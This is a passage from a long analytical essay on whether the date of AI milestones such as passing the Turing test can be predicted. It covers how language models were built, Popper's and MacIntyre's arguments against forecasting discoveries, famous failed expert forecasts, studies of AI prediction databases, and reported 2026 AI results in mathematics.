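Kurzweil answered in 2002 that machines would learn by interacting with people. He conceded more than he had to, because the models that passed the test learned mostly from written text, the source Kapor had ruled out.

Kapor also doubted that anyone could build a mind on the idea that the brain processes information. He wrote that every age explains the body with its own technology, and he expected science to drop the computer metaphor in time. His examples were the brain as a telephone switchboard and the heart as a pump. The second example works against him, because the heart is still considered a pump. A stronger objection is that engineers did not have to settle whether the brain is a computer to make a computer talk like a person.

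### How engineers built the models

The route to a passing machine had five main steps.

Word representations came first. A network represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers as it learns to predict which words occur near each other, so words that people use in similar ways end up with similar numbers. Researchers were doing this by the early 2000s, and in 2013 a team at Google made the method fast enough for very large collections of text. The numbers come to reflect relationships that nobody programmed in, such as that "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman".

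In 2017 other Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that updates its representation of each word by weighing the other words in the passage, a process called attention. Earlier networks had used attention too, but they still processed text one word at a time. The transformer dropped this word-by-word processing, so many chips could work on a passage at once. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, not on conversation.

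In 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the model, its data and its computing power grow. With enough data and training, the loss is proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is roughly the number of adjustable connections, so a model ten times larger has about 16 per cent less loss. These scaling laws gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models, but they did not predict what a model with a given loss would be able to do.

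A model with only this training continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. In 2022 OpenAI published a way to fix this using human feedback. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and its scores guided further training. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model more than a hundred times larger.

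The last step was the persona prompt that Jones and Bergen wrote for their three-party test. The prompt left GPT-4.5's weights unchanged, but the model won twice as often with it as without it.

The 2022 step bears on Deutsch's claim that programmers could not automate the judge in a Turing test without first knowing how to write an AGI. OpenAI made a rough automatic judge of conversation by training its second network to copy human verdicts. Deutsch can say that the result is not an AGI, and he may be right, but then a machine can pass a conversation test without being one, and his argument no longer supports a claim about when machines will pass.

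The builders also could only partly explain how their models work, although they wrote the design and the training procedure. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, with the idea that ever larger models would bring leaps in ability. According to the article, his working hypothesis is that we still don't know what makes intelligence possible.

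### Was there a breakthrough?

On one reading of this history, no breakthrough was necessary. Each step improved on what researchers already had, and the largest gains came with more computing power. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, GPT-3.5 convinced judges in 20 per cent of games, slightly fewer than ELIZA's 22 per cent, while its successor GPT-4 convinced them in almost half. OpenAI kept most details of GPT-4 secret, but described it as another transformer that learned from text and then from human feedback. If that description leaves out nothing important, language models went from doing worse than a 1960s chatbot to nearly passing the two-party test without any new principle.

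This reading would be wrong if the methods of 2016 still failed with today's data and computing power, and there is some evidence that they would. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", from OpenAI, compared transformers with an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. The older network predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as a transformer did, but it did worse further into the passage, which matters for anything as long as a conversation. But researchers have since designed networks without attention that perform nearly as well as transformers of moderate size, so the field might have found another way if nobody had thought of the transformer.

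Another reading is that the breakthrough came in machine learning, not in the theory of intelligence. The transformer is the obvious candidate. Another is the discovery that a system trained only to predict text picks up a wide range of abilities once it is large enough. This reading changes step 2 but preserves the breakthrough argument, which requires only an indispensable idea whose arrival nobody could have dated in advance. A forecast from before 2017 that described the method and gave a rough date for it would be strong evidence against this reading.

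Both candidates are doubtful because people had already partly stated them. Rosenblatt recommended more layers in 1964, and in 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon produced English-like text from the statistics of letters and words. Nobody knew how well such methods would work at a very large scale. The answer was more an experimental result than a new idea, but its date was just as hard to predict.

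For the tests that machines have passed, the evidence best supports the view that engineers needed several new ideas about training networks. None of these ideas was a theory of intelligence, and at least some had substitutes. Step 2 as stated is therefore false for short tests, but the weaker claim that passing required some unforeseen idea may be true.

Defenders of step 2 can still answer that the tests were too weak, and that passing a proper test requires a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet. There is some support for this in the researchers' own findings. Judges relied mostly on style and social manner. In the 2023 study, judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine, so stronger judges might expose it.

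If a model of the present kind passed under the rules of the Long Bet or the Metaculus question, that would count against this answer. Failing to say in advance which test is strong enough would also count against it, because a critic who raises the standard after every pass can never be proved wrong. Kapor has committed himself to a test, but Deutsch has not, and his remark about unsure judges suggests that he would not accept a longer conversation as evidence either.

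### The same dispute about general intelligence

Researchers are having a similar argument about whether AGI needs new ideas, which is a separate question because a machine might fool judges without having general intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of language models in early 2026 that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that by June he had softened a little, calling better language models a possible but slow path while still seeing "a requirement for new paradigms". 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises an interview in which Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling until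 2025. He thinks more scale will still help, but that research matters most again because models generalise much worse than people do. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) likewise reports his view that progress now depends on new ideas.

Others expect known methods to be enough, or nearly enough. The News International says Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta talk about reaching superintelligence by scaling language models, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* describes scientists as torn over whether AGI requires something beyond the transformer. Nearly all the people quoted have money at stake. LeCun's company raised $1.03 billion to pursue an alternative, and investors have valued Sutskever's at $32 billion, while the large laboratories have spent far more on scaling.

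Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two camps. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) reports that he thinks AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs" in areas such as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. He rejects LeCun's view that language models are a dead end and is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI.

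McCarthy thought new ideas were needed and concluded that nobody could predict the date. Hassabis also thinks they are needed, but he gives dates. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he put AGI five to eight years away. His estimate fell to three to five years by June and two to three by October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The middle of his range moved from about 2032 to about 2029 in eight months. He may think that some of the missing ideas have been found, or that AGI needs fewer of them than he had supposed.

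## The logical argument that discoveries cannot be predicted

Karl Popper and some later philosophers claimed that predicting a discovery is impossible in principle. Most writers who rely on step 3 of the breakthrough argument make a weaker claim. Walsh finds breakthroughs very hard to predict, and Allen and Greaves say that they don't arrive on time, but more data or better methods might make them easier to predict. Hassabis thinks that AGI needs new breakthroughs, and he still gives dates for it. If step 3 is a truth of logic, he cannot have good grounds for those dates, however well he knows the field.

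### Popper's five steps

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should predict the course of history by discovering the laws or trends behind it. Marx's forecast that capitalism must break down into socialism is the standard example. Popper published his criticisms in the 1940s but later decided that he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He added what he considered a refutation in a 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also opens the Spanish edition, Popper (1972), *La miseria del historicismo*. It has five steps:

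- P1: The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- P2: Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
- P3: So nobody can predict the future course of history.
- P4: So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
- P5: So the main aim of historicism is misconceived.

P2 is a broader version of step 3, since it covers all growth in scientific knowledge and not only conceptual breakthroughs.

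Popper limited his conclusion in two ways. First, he ruled out predicting events only insofar as new knowledge may influence them, and he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. This limit doesn't exempt the Turing test, because engineers had to learn a good deal before they could build a machine that passes. Second, he ruled out prediction only by "rational or scientific methods". McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, concludes that Popper refuted Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West* and relied on intuition. For the same reason, Popper's argument could show only that Kurzweil had no scientific basis for his date of 2029, not that the date is wrong.

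Popper had a separate objection to forecasts like Kurzweil's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A law holds everywhere, while a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. By this standard, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend, even if his graph shows a straight line. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* raises the question of how Kurzweil would respond to P2. Kurzweil's best answer is probably his comparison of research to a gas, but it works only when progress depends on many small discoveries.

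### Why Popper thought knowledge unpredictable

Popper's short defence of P2 is that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. McDonough quotes the line with "know" in place of "anticipate". That version is true by definition, because nobody knows today what they will first learn tomorrow, but it doesn't show that discoveries can't be forecast. People can often anticipate what they will learn, at least in part. A patient waiting for a blood test doesn't know the result but may know that it will arrive on Thursday.

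Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a similar objection. In its example, a professor tells the class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't show that there will be any. The objection is fair, although Popper did write "if", and the article says that unforeseen discoveries will probably go on influencing history. Popper also needs this modest forecast about history to reach P3, so his refutation of historicism depends on a little historicism.

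In his longer defence, Popper claimed to prove that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. For example, a mathematician who wanted to know today which proof she will find tomorrow would have to work through tomorrow's reasoning, and then she would have found the proof today. Popper extended the claim to groups of predictors who study one another, and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

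Popper had published a version of this proof in 1950, in a two-part paper on indeterminism in physics, but by 1957 he was no longer satisfied with it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in the 1950 paper. Two concern missing information, since a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing or store enough information about itself to predict itself accurately. The third uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone could build a better computer that refuses mathematical questions and prints an error message, and that this computer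 could easily predict its own response.

Other writers still defend the idea. Izolda Takács, for example, treats self-prediction as a logical paradox and argues that an all-knowing predictor could not exist even in the abstract. But a forecaster doesn't need to know everything, or have a complete description of anyone's mind, to predict when a machine will pass the Turing test.

### MacIntyre's wheel and Deutsch's prophecies

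The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. In the Stone Age, a forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the description has already invented it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, since the forecaster must state the concept to predict it. He used this argument against managers and officials who claim that social science lets them predict.

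The contradiction in MacIntyre's story arises because the forecaster cannot say what a wheel is without revealing its design. The same difficulty affects any forecast that depends on a concept nobody has yet. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes the example of the ancient Romans, who had never thought of electronic computers and so could not predict how they would affect society. Likewise, Aristotle could not have asked the questions of quantum electrodynamics, the modern theory of light and matter.

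Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). For him, prediction means drawing conclusions about the future from a good explanation, and prophecy means claiming to know what nobody can know yet. Popper instead called a statement about the future a scientific prediction if it was conditional, meaning that one thing will happen if another does, and a prophecy if it was unconditional. He allowed that astronomers can prophesy eclipses, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of human societies. In Deutsch's terms, an eclipse forecast is a prediction because it follows from a good explanation.

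Deutsch would call giving a date for an event that depends on an idea nobody has had prophecy rather than prediction. This distinction is useful for sorting forecasts by the reasons behind them. By that standard, Kurzweil's case for cheaper computing was stronger than his case for understanding the brain. But the distinction cannot show that every forecast of the Turing test was a prophecy, because one must first show that the date was unknowable before applying the label.

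### The content of an idea and the date of a solution

The wheel story works because the forecaster describes the invention by its design. Suppose the forecaster had said instead that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones than dragging them. The listener would have understood without either of them inventing anything. The forecast might be poor, but it is coherent because it describes the discovery by what it will do.

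Forecasts of the Turing test all predict what a machine will achieve without saying how. In 1950 Turing could say what a machine had to do without having any of the ideas that later made it possible, and nobody needed to describe a transformer to predict that a machine would pass. Mises Wire mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. It raises the example as a possible reply to Popper but does not pursue it, although it is the better reply for anyone interested in dates.

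A defender of Popper can answer that to give a date, a forecaster needs both a description of the goal and some evidence of how long the search for a solution will take. That is true, and in computing people can date some results but not others. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes a million single-digit multiplications (1,000 × 1,000), plus the additions. A programmer can therefore work out how long a computer will need before knowing any digit of the answer.

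A program can search for a proof of an unproved statement by trying every possible proof in turn. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, but there may be no way to tell beforehand how long that will take, or whether a proof exists at all. Work that Turing published in 1936 implies that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, though people can work out the running times of many particular programs. Logic therefore rules out a method for predicting when every result will be found, though predicting the date of a particular result may still be possible.

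In these terms, Turing treated the programming as a long multiplication in his 1950 estimate, while McCarthy thought it was more like searching for a proof. No theorem about predictors can settle who was right.

### Predicting other people's discoveries

Popper's proof concerns predictors who try to foresee their own results. It doesn't directly apply to most people who have forecast the passing of the Turing test, because they were not building the machine. Someone who counts the chips that a laboratory buys, or who extrapolates the fall in a model's training loss, is not trying to predict the laboratory's next idea.

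Popper could reply that the forecaster and the laboratory belong to the same society, and that no society can predict its own future knowledge. This reply holds for the content of a discovery, because if an outsider worked out what the laboratory was going to discover, someone in the society would already have discovered it. But it doesn't rule out predicting the date, because telling the laboratory that it will succeed around 2030 gives it nothing it could use to succeed sooner.

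Rummens and Cuypers have a stronger result, which also covers predictions about others. They accept that in a deterministic universe, where each state fixes all later ones, an observer outside the universe could predict everything. A predictor inside it could not, even with unlimited computing power and perfect information. They imagine a predictor who must write down either 0 or 1 to say how a certain person will vote in a referendum. The person sees the prediction before voting and always does the opposite. Call the prediction *P* and the vote *A*. To succeed, the predictor needs *P* = *A*, but the voter makes sure that *A* = not-*P*. The predictor therefore has to solve

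*P* = not-*P*,

which has no solution. The voter doesn't need free will for this. A computer programmed to print 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would defeat the predictor just as well.

The paradox depends on the voter seeing the prediction and wanting to defy it. AI researchers don't time their discoveries to prove forecasts wrong, and a forecaster who worried that they might could keep the prediction secret. Publishing a forecast can still change what happens. McDonough argues that Marx helped to prevent the revolution he forecast, because capitalists could read his books and reform their practices in time. A published date for the Turing test could just as easily bring the event forward by attracting money and talent. Both effects make the date less certain, but it can still be estimated.

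Rummens and Cuypers wanted to show that nobody inside the universe can predict everything, so they also needed only one event that a given predictor must get wrong. They did not show that any particular event in the history of technology is unpredictable. Mises Wire makes a similar point about Popper, that somebody may know a few of the important developments of the future even if nobody can know them all. Hudelson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, went further in 1980 and argued that Popper had not even ruled out discoverable laws of social development.

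### Certainty and probability

Popper's proof was part of his case against a very demanding idea of prediction that he associated with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and velocity of every particle and could calculate the whole future from them. Popper replied that tiny differences in the starting conditions can grow enormous, so nobody can say how accurately they would need to know the present. He developed these arguments in *The Open Universe* (1982). The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, agrees with Popper about Laplace and finds it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty".

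But a forecast can be useful without being certain. Small errors grow in weather forecasts too, so meteorologists give probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. Popper's proof does not rule out giving a machine a 60 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by a certain year. MacIntyre accepted that statistical regularities, such as the rise in colds each winter, make parts of social life predictable even when nobody understands the causes.

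McDonough traces P2 to Popper's general picture of the world, in which some things are regular, like clocks, and others irregular, like clouds. Popper thought that more of the world resembles clouds than scientists like to suppose. McDonough gives the example of a tax cut, whose effect on growth an economist might predict for the next few years but not for fifty or a hundred. This is a good reason to trust long forecasts less than short ones, and it fits Armstrong's finding that Kurzweil's predictions for twenty years ahead did worse than his predictions for ten. But it shows only that prediction gets gradually less reliable, whereas Popper had claimed that it fails for strictly logical reasons.

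Deutsch doesn't accept that forecasters can fall back on probabilities. He points out that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had not thought of them, and nobody can assign a probability to something they have never conceived. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to forecast the whole of the twenty-first century, but less so for the Turing test, because forecasters knew from 1950 what event they were forecasting and only the method was unknown. They have to estimate the chance that some method will be found in time. Such an estimate is logically possible, but logic doesn't help in arriving at a number.

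### A goal that already exists in nature

Human brains prove that a physical system can hold a conversation, as the Turing test demands, whereas nobody in the Stone Age had seen a wheel. No such proof exists for a time machine or a faster-than-light spaceship, so anyone forecasting when one will be built must first allow for the possibility that physics rules it out. That possibility is much smaller for a machine that passes the Turing test, even if Gelernter is right that consciousness might depend on the brain's chemistry.

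A working example also gives researchers something to examine, which the forecaster in MacIntyre's story lacks. But brains and human writing were available long before anyone knew how to exploit them.

An example in nature is still a poor guide to when a machine will match it. Birds had been flying for many millions of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and nobody could tell from watching them which century that would happen in. So the human brain is good evidence against the claim that a machine can never pass the Turing test, but it doesn't resolve McCarthy's doubts, which were only about the date.

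### Steps that nobody can list

Popper and MacIntyre are right that nobody can state the content of a radically new idea before somebody has it. For a project that needs such an idea, this rules out the most familiar way of estimating how long the work will take, because that method requires knowing what jobs remain. An engineer estimating when a bridge will be finished lists the remaining jobs, estimates the time for each and adds up the times, allowing for jobs that can be done in parallel. Turing's calculation in 1950 was a rough version of this method.

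If a project depends on an idea that nobody has had, an engineer can name the problem the idea should solve but cannot divide the work of finding it into tasks. When Hassabis estimates that one or two breakthroughs are missing, he is counting the problems he can see. Each may take several ideas to solve, and solving one may reveal more problems.

The list may also contain steps that turn out to be unnecessary. The engineers who built GPT-4.5 did not have to finish any of the brain research that Kurzweil was counting on in 2002. They relied instead on the transformer and on training with human rankings. Kurzweil's plan included neither, and he could hardly have added them, since describing either in enough detail to schedule the work would have meant inventing it. Justifying a date therefore requires something other than a list of steps, such as a measured trend or the time people have taken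 to solve similar problems.

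## How past attempts to date discoveries turned out

People have been predicting when discoveries will happen for more than a century, and many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check step 3 of the breakthrough argument against the results. Step 3 requires errors that nobody knows how to correct, because some predictions are too early and others too late, by widely varying amounts. Frequent errors aren't enough, because if forecasters were always too optimistic by the same proportion, we could lengthen every estimated wait to match.

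### A bet about consciousness

In June 1998, Christof Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers were discussing consciousness in a bar during a conference in Bremen (Zimmer 2023, New York Times). Koch had worked for years with Francis Crick on what they called the neural correlate of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with a conscious experience. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* reports that Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a "clear" neural pattern of this kind by 2023.

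Koch had picked a comparatively easy target, because experimenters can look for a pattern in the brain and could find one without solving the hard problem of why there is any experience at all.

The experiments that decided the bet were an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand which results would count against each. They tested integrated information theory and global workspace theory, the two theories that Mono used to argue that GPT-4.5 is not conscious. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images such as faces and letters. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as the image was visible. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the image disappeared. The recordings did not clearly show either, though some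 of each theory's other predictions were correct.

The researchers presented their first results in New York in June 2023, and Koch conceded his bet with Chalmers on stage. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that he still called the outcome "a victory for science". The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Scientific American that nobody had expected a single experiment to refute either theory. Koch then offered to renew the bet for another 25 years, until 2048, and Chalmers accepted.

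Koch made much the same mistake as Kurzweil, who expected better scanners to lead to an understanding of the brain. The instruments improved greatly between 1998 and 2023, but researchers still disagreed about which theory of consciousness was right.

But Chalmers made a dated forecast too, that nobody would find the pattern within 25 years, and he was right. We can't tell from one yes-or-no bet whether he had good judgement or luck. Still, he had a sensible reason for doubt, since in 1998 the field had no agreed theory or agreed way to measure experience. Perhaps an expert can tell that a discovery is far off without being able to say when it will come. If so, step 3 would not undermine sceptical forecasts. However, some famous cases suggest that experts can't do this.

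### Experts who expected a longer wait

In the summer of 1901 the Wright brothers tested a glider that produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. Discouraged, Wilbur told his brother Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years", as he recalled in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France. They flew in December 1903, and Wilbur said he had avoided predictions ever since. Orville's biographer Fred Kelly quotes Wilbur as saying "a thousand years", so the number may not be exact, but in both versions Wilbur expected a very long wait.

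Few people knew more about the problem than Wilbur Wright, but he did not foresee a solution that he would soon help find. His forecast assumed that the difficulties of that summer would continue. Within months the brothers had stopped trusting the tables, built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of about two hundred wing shapes.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is the best-known example of an expert who was wrong in this way, and probably the least fair. On 12 September 1933 The Times reported a talk in which he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine" (reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). The remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London. According to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction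 while waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row.

Szilard's idea used the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and about eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. People often date the idea to within a day of the Times report, but that date depends on Szilard's later memory, and some accounts date it only to late 1933.

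Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction within weeks or months after Rutherford dismissed atomic power, but he did not yet know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, about nine years after Rutherford's remark.

Rutherford's remark may not have been a forecast, however. As Backreaction explains, he was talking about firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator, which is a hopeless way to produce power. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work, and deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that he understood the energy in the atom better than anyone and was afraid of its release. But in 1923, nine years before the neutron was discovered, he had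 expressed similar doubts in an interview that a New Zealand newspaper reported as *The Power of the Atom*. He may simply have been sceptical, with good reason at the time.

If Jenkin is right that Rutherford was hiding his opinion, the story is not evidence about forecasting. If Jenkin is wrong, Rutherford was right about one method and Szilard found another. Either way, the story is weaker evidence for step 3 than its fame suggests. It does show that when an expert rules out one method, people can easily take that to mean the discovery is a long way off.

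Tomaso Poggio's mistake is harder to excuse. In 2014 he forecast that image description was at least twenty years off, and Google proved him wrong within a month. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of Kurzweil's latest book, says that Google had done exactly what Poggio "deemed impossible", but he had only called it distant. Google had joined two existing kinds of network, one for recognising objects and one for producing sentences, and several other groups had similar systems at about the same time. Poggio had therefore misjudged the current state of research as well as its future. Someone who had asked the other laboratories about their work that October could have given a far better date.

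In his defence, the early programs made absurd mistakes, and he may have had a higher standard in mind. According to the review, his forecast was about computers that could "interpret images on their own", which covers much more than writing a caption.

Stories about experts' failed predictions have survived because they make the experts look foolish. People rarely retell the correct predictions, so even a large number of these stories can't show how often experts are wrong. Measuring that requires a collection of predictions that someone chose before checking whether they came true.

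### A database of AI forecasts

The closest equivalent for AI is a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute gathered by searching the literature. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, who later had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

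The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years away. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the work sound important but far enough away that forecasters won't be proved wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate a life expectancy fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives the joke little support.

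Their most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The column they had apparently used recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible answers. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had got it wrong, and Armstrong worked out new figures with the forecasters sorted by occupation:

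| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who work on AGI are the most hopeful of the groups, perhaps because few people would choose that work if they thought AGI was a century away. The table doesn't show which group is right.

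Armstrong and Sotala also found that the predictions that had already failed had much the same spread as the rest, but there were only fifteen of them, too few to support much of a conclusion. Until AI arrives, a forecast can be proved wrong only when its date passes without AI, so a forecast that is too late may go undetected for decades. Every known error in the database in 2012 was therefore too optimistic, and this would have been true even if the forecasters had been too pessimistic on average.

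Some past predictions were too optimistic. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its five case studies. McCarthy and three colleagues had proposed that ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. McCarthy, who later held that nobody could predict human-level AI, had thus made a similar kind of prediction himself.

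But people who publish dates are not typical of their field. When Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them seem to have expected human-level AI to take more than forty years, and they were right. The database counts the whole survey as one prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the other early forecasts. Much of the field's reputation for overconfidence may come from the few people who were confident enough to publish dates.

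Forecasters who gave the standard answer of about twenty years in 2005 were predicting a date between 2021 and 2030. In October 2026 Hassabis put AGI two or three years away. If he is right, some of those forecasters will have been roughly correct, as will Kurzweil. But the database shows that experts disagreed so widely that most of them must have been far off, whatever the true date.

### Effort and insight

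Armstrong and Sotala offered an explanation for these poor dates. Some forecasters think AI will come from "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money, and others think it will take new and unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well, at least when they are not running the project themselves. Video games usually come out late, but not absurdly late, even though making one takes a lot of creative work. The gains of Moore's law come from grind on the largest scale, where the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a steady curve.

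Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Mathematicians seldom tried to estimate when it would be proved. Armstrong and Sotala thought its age hinted that a proof was not imminent, but that any estimate would need much wider error bars than an estimate for grind. AI would be even harder to predict if it needed insight, because nobody knew which ideas it was missing, whereas mathematicians knew what they had to prove.

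They allowed one exception. If several different ideas could each lead to AI, the date would be less uncertain because it would not depend on any one of them. They wanted good grounds for believing that several ideas could, and in 2012 nobody had any. Researchers have since built networks without attention that come close to transformers, which is some evidence that more than one idea could work.

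This is a more careful version of step 3 than McCarthy's, because a forecast with wide error bars is still a forecast. It also puts a burden of proof on people like Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala point out that predicting a date for AI from computing power assumes that steady work is enough, so the forecaster must first show that no new insight is needed. They found that forecasters often hadn't shown this.

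### Counting conjectures

Mathematics is a good field for studying the timing of insights because mathematicians write down their open problems. We can date when someone proposed a conjecture and, if it has been resolved, when someone proved or refuted it.

AI Impacts collected the conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, looked up when each was posed and when it was resolved, if it had been, and updated the list in 2020. The share still open declined with age along an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On this curve, about half of all open conjectures would still be open 117 years later, however old they already were, so the age of the Riemann hypothesis didn't indicate whether a proof was near.

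Individual solutions were unpredictable, but the overall rate seemed useful for forecasting. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.6 of a hundred open problems a year, or 18 in 34 years.

A different list gives a similar picture up to the end of 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top hundred were resolved each year. The record had been four. In the six months before December 2026 the count was 32, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The old average must therefore have been below one a year, which agrees with AI Impacts' curve. That curve would have predicted about 0.3 solutions for those six months, roughly a hundredth of the actual number.

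The cause was AI. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 long-standing problems it had given its agents (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), about 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Ninety of the problems were among the top 500 on a list of open problems that AI models had ranked. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which a fast computer can search for without much insight. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT Pro.

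These results make it harder to separate routine work from insight. If a laboratory can give a machine 4,000 problems and get solutions to 9 per cent of them at a few hours each, it can produce insights in large numbers. It can't predict which problems the machine will solve, but it might be able to estimate how many. Kurzweil's comparison of research to a gas was weak when progress needed a few big ideas from a few people, but it becomes more plausible when there are hundreds of ideas. The estimate would still be rough. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, and nobody could have predicted 9 per cent from that figure without knowing how much harder the new problems were.

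### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of Armstrong and Sotala's own example, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's model Claude and written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines, the two organisations that look after Lean and its library of theorems confirmed it the next day, and by 25 November Alpöge's colleagues had cut it to about 76,000 lines.

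Alpöge said this took insight as well as effort. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then came up with steps that left him "in awe". But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has done much to promote Lean among mathematicians, said that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. Watt's steam engine also worked before anyone could explain it.

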